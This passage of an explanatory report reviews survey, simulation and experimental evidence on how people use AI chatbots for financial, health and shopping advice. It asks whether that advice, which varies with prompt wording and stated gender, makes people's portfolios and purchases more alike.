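In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February survey of 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center, in which 49 per cent used chatbots and 20 per cent used them for medical advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29 per cent of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. Some of these people have little access to a doctor, so a doctor may never get the chance to correct advice that doesn't suit them. In a KFF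 poll from March, 19 per cent of those who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18 per cent said the same of not having a regular provider.

Estimates for financial advice vary much more. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of these, 18 per cent had asked an AI tool, or about 14 per cent of all adults. EMARKETER's *Gen Zers use AI, but do they trust it for banking?* (2026) reports a TD Bank survey in which 55 per cent had used AI to help make financial decisions.

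Gallup's figure is probably the more reliable. According to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026), it comes from 5,075 members of a panel that Gallup recruits at random. It may still be too low. Of those who sought guidance, 73 per cent did their own internet research, and Pew found that 60 per cent of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so some of those who searched online probably got AI-written advice without counting it as such.

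A few companies account for most of this use. In the Pew survey, 44 per cent of adults, or about nine in ten chatbot users, used ChatGPT. Gemini followed with 24 per cent, Copilot with 17, Meta AI with 14, Grok with 8 and Claude with 6. These shares add up to more than twice the share of adults who use any chatbot, so many people use several. The survey does not show whether they compare the answers.

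Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives each company's share of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites, using estimates from the traffic analysis firm Similarweb.

| Chatbot | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The other four | 10.5% | 6.9% |

The chance that two randomly chosen visits went to the same chatbot fell from 56 to 40 per cent over the year. These figures leave out apps, which matter most for Gemini and Copilot. Advice may have diversified less, since ChatGPT and Gemini gave 94 per cent of invented clients the same portfolio in one audit.

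### What people write in their prompts

For *AI Financial Advice*, the economist Taha Choukhmane and three colleagues recruited about 1,000 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender and income. Each person described their finances as they would to a chatbot, then asked how much to spend over the next year and how to divide their savings between shares and safer options.

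The descriptions averaged 43 words, and about a third included a dollar amount. Across the three messages, 43 per cent of people used a word related to risk preference, so more than half left the subject out, as Anna and Ben did. Real users may raise it even less often, because the survey's instructions had already mentioned safer options. The 43 per cent also comes from a keyword count, which cannot distinguish a wish for safety from a general question about risk.

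When people left details out of their prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled them in with standard advice. Only 6 per cent of people mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but 83 per cent of the answers did, often by recommending an emergency fund. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 4 per cent of the prompts and 59 per cent of the answers.

### A simulated lifetime of advice

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed the model's advice every year from age 22 to 89. Each year had four steps:

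1. A program picked a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program drew random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, which set the starting point for the next year.

In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 wanted to invest for slow growth in a "somewhat safe way". GPT-5.2 recommended saving 15 to 30 per cent of income, building an emergency fund from $1,000 up to several months' expenses, and buying a broad share fund or a retirement fund. GPT-5 Mini took the middle of the range, 22.5 per cent or $6,633, and put $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 (85 per cent) in shares, even though the user had asked for safety. This split depends partly on how GPT-5 Mini interpreted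 the advice.

The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, which treats saving as a way to spread spending over a lifetime. In the standard version, people save while they earn and draw on their savings when they retire or lose a job. They hold fewer shares as they age because they have fewer years of wages left to make up for a loss.

| | Survey respondents now | If they followed GPT-5.2 |
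|---|---|---|
| Own any shares | About two-thirds | Over 99% |
| Percentage in shares, among owners | About 40% | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Have less than $10,000 saved | Over 20% in every age group | Almost no one after 30 |

The advice would bring most people closer to the theory. It also favoured diversified funds and reduced the allocation to shares after age 45. It worked less well after setbacks. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had savings.

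Some convergence on this advice would be an improvement. Most people with no emergency savings lack them for reasons other than preference, and the theory implies that nearly everyone should own at least a few shares. But the comparison makes the advice look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated people followed it every year, while the respondents' savings reflect real lapses and family emergencies.

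How many shares to own depends more on preference. The researchers estimated the level of risk aversion at which each model's advice would be optimal, and got 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where higher numbers mean more caution. The two companies' models therefore seem to share a moderately cautious default on questions written by ordinary people. However, GPT-5 Mini translated both models' answers, which may have made them look more alike. Each estimate is also a single number for a whole population, so readers cannot tell from it whether either model gave the cautious advice to the cautious people.

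### How much of the variety comes from the question

To find out why advice varied, the researchers repeated the simulation using one group's prompts at a time. The simulated people had identical luck, so the differences came from what each group wrote and how GPT-5.2 responded.

| Prompts compared | Wealth at age 60 | Average percentage in risky assets |
|---|---|---|
| Low against high financial literacy | 4.1% lower | 2.4 points lower |
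| No experience of AI financial advice against some | 5.7% lower | No clear difference |
| Women against men | 4.1% lower | 3.5 points lower |

People without experience of AI advice ended up with less mainly because the model told them to save less.

To separate the effect of the question from the effect of stating the writer's gender, the researchers took the 83 per cent of prompts that did not reveal gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Prompts written by women led to 0.92 points less in risky assets than prompts written by men, whichever label was added. The label "woman" lowered the figure by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the prompt. The prompts therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the combined 1.46-point gap, and the label for about one-third.

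That split may not hold for the full 3.5-point gap, because the experiment left out prompts that stated the writer's gender, and the difference was larger among those. The gaps are also small compared with the effect of a stated attitude, which moved the advice by at least 20 points per step in Bakshi and colleagues' audit.

Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "strategy" and "crypto". Some of these differences reflect real circumstances that should affect the advice. Choukhmane told her that men and women also differ in life expectancy and income risk, and that a model making such inferences should ideally say so. But a saver willing to take risks could get cautious advice only because they don't know investment terms, and such variety in advice has little to do with what people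 want.

The advice also depends on the question. Most answers in the simulation recommended broad funds. But when researchers asked for an actively managed portfolio, a version of ChatGPT kept 18 to 20 per cent of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026). Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI also concentrated on large technology companies. Savers who ask for stock tips may therefore converge on much riskier investments than savers who ask how to invest.

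### Whether people follow the advice

The simulation assumed that people follow AI advice completely. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who had workplace pensions. Each divided an imaginary pension between 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their choice. The portfolios came from two OpenAI models given identical information, but GPT-4 Turbo's was bold and GPT-4o's was cautious.

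After seeing the advice, 81 per cent changed their portfolio. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Overall, 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. People who saw the bold portfolio took more risk, but their expected return per unit of risk was no better.

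Suppose Anna would put 90 per cent of her portfolio in shares and Ben 20 per cent, and both see a recommendation of 60 per cent. If each moves 37 per cent of the way towards it, Anna ends at 79 per cent and Ben at 35. If a whole population did this, the spread of its portfolios would shrink by 37 per cent. The experiment measured how far apart people's choices moved when they saw two different recommendations, so it did not test this directly.

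The advice could have more influence in practice, because Choi and colleagues' participants had already made a choice before they saw it, while someone who asks a chatbot first has no earlier choice to keep. It could also have less, because people may change an imaginary pension more readily than a real one. The experiment took place in spring 2024, when people had less experience with chatbots.

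### When a human adviser is involved

Many people get AI advice through a professional. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied this at a large German savings bank. The AI was a machine-learning model built to assess personal loans as investments, not a chatbot. Bankers saw its advice and had the final say on a second version of the advice, which differed from the original but was no worse on average.

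Customers visiting a branch received money to invest and made their first decisions before seeing advice. They were randomly shown the AI's version, the bankers' version with the AI's part in it disclosed, or the bankers' version described as purely human. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier loans, and did better financially as a result. Disclosing the AI's part made no significant difference.

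These observations come from real customers, but the explanation is an inference that rests partly on a separate online experiment. Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice, and they found no evidence that people thought the advice was better.

If that is right, a human adviser could increase the influence of whatever model the bank uses. Gallup's survey is consistent with this: 79 per cent of Americans have at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, compared with about 30 per cent for AI's. Whether customers' choices would become more alike depends on how much advisers change the model's advice. The loan experiment measured the quality of advice by how well the investments performed, so it cannot show whether advisers would adapt the advice to each customer.

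### Different brands recommended, similar brands missing

The choice of provider clearly affects shopping advice. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) gave 215 requests for product recommendations to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with web search switched on. They measured overlap by dividing the number of brands that both companies' models recommended by the number that at least one company's models recommended. For example, two lists of four brands with two in common would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

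The average score was 0.35 between the two companies' models, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 between repeated answers from the same model, so a shopper would see more new brands by switching to the other company's model than by asking the same one again.

The researchers, who work at a firm that advises brands on marketing to AI, also report that the two companies' models usually fail to recommend a brand for the same reason. They sorted 7,763 cases in which neither company's models recommended a relevant brand into three types: the brand never appeared in the search records or the answer, it appeared in the search records but not the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The type was the same for both companies in 95.1 per cent of cases.

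This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. In nearly all the cases, the brand had never appeared, so the two companies would have matched 93.0 per cent of the time by chance. Among the 450 cases in which the brand got further with at least one company, they matched only 15 per cent of the time. The researchers also selected brands that both companies had left out, so the result cannot show that the two leave out the same brands unusually often. That would require a baseline for how often both would leave out a brand if their omissions were unrelated, as in Bommasani and colleagues' measure.

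Agreement rose from 81 per cent for leading brands to 99.6 per cent for small regional ones. An obscure brand may therefore stay invisible whichever chatbot a shopper uses. The same could happen to an uncommon treatment or savings product, but the study did not include medical or financial advice.

### How products differ from the tested models

Most audits send a single message to a model that has no record of the user. A chatbot that people use at home may have system instructions (text the company places before the user's message), memory of earlier conversations, and web search. These features could make advice more uniform or more personal.

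System instructions give every user the same starting point, which tends to make responses more uniform unless the instructions tell the model to ask what the user wants. *AI Financial Advice* gives some idea of their possible effect. The study replaced people's own words with a detailed prompt that told GPT-5.2 to act as a regulated professional, mentioned financial theory and supplied complete data about the person. The advice improved overall, relying less on round numbers and handling job losses better, but its implied risk aversion barely changed, from 5.2 to 4.7.

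Memory could help Ben if he once mentioned his fear of losses and the chatbot applied it to a later question. However, this depends on users having earlier conversations to draw on. CUHK Business School describes data from Chinese investors in which 40 per cent of users asked only one question about shares, and 8.5 per cent asked more than 20. Memory could also preserve an attitude the user no longer has. It could also bring a user's gender into a conversation where they never mentioned it, which the experiment with labels suggests would slightly change the advice.

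Search affects companies' products differently. In Jack and colleagues' study, 43 to 52 per cent of the brands that Anthropic's models recommended did not appear in the recorded search data, compared with 8 to 29 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers infer that Anthropic's models relied more on their training, though the study did not record the full text of the pages the models read. Ross and Lo found that search can also reduce variety between users.

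No one appears to have compared the advice the same people get from a full product and from the bare model behind it. Until someone does, the audits are better evidence of a model's default behaviour than of what regular users see.

### Whether people's choices are becoming more alike

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It examines 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For the shares of 2,340 companies, it compares five-minute periods during each outage with the same times on the previous five trading days.

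Trading volume among individual investors fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some were using it to trade. Share prices also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4 per cent of price movements across the market during outages, compared with 17.0 per cent at other times. The study concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs and trades more alike.

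The outages make a good natural experiment because investors did not choose when they happened. But the study had no data on individual accounts or on what anyone asked ChatGPT. Prices reflect everyone's trades, including those of professionals who also lost access. The people who rely most on ChatGPT may have stopped trading, which could make the remaining investors look more varied even if nobody changed their mind. Decisions made within minutes may also be a poor guide to how people invest for retirement.

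*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used AI agents to repeat classic studies of herding, in which investors ignore their own information and copy others. The agents herded less than people had. This result and the previous one could both be true, although they seem to conflict, because investors who never copy each other will still make similar trades if they all consult the same adviser.

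*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) found that the average similarity between American institutional investors' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2017–22, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The paper links the rise to AI because of its timing. Nearly all of the later period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and other changes, such as the growth of index funds, could also have contributed.

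To learn whether AI advice makes ordinary people's choices more alike, researchers would need to follow people before and after they start using it and compare them with similar people who don't. They would need to measure the spread of choices as well as the average. They would also need to know what each person wants, because portfolios could become more similar either when bold savers like Anna give up shares they wanted or when people stop leaving their pensions in cash by mistake. No published study appears to have done this for investments, and medical treatment does not yet seem to have even an equivalent of the outage study.
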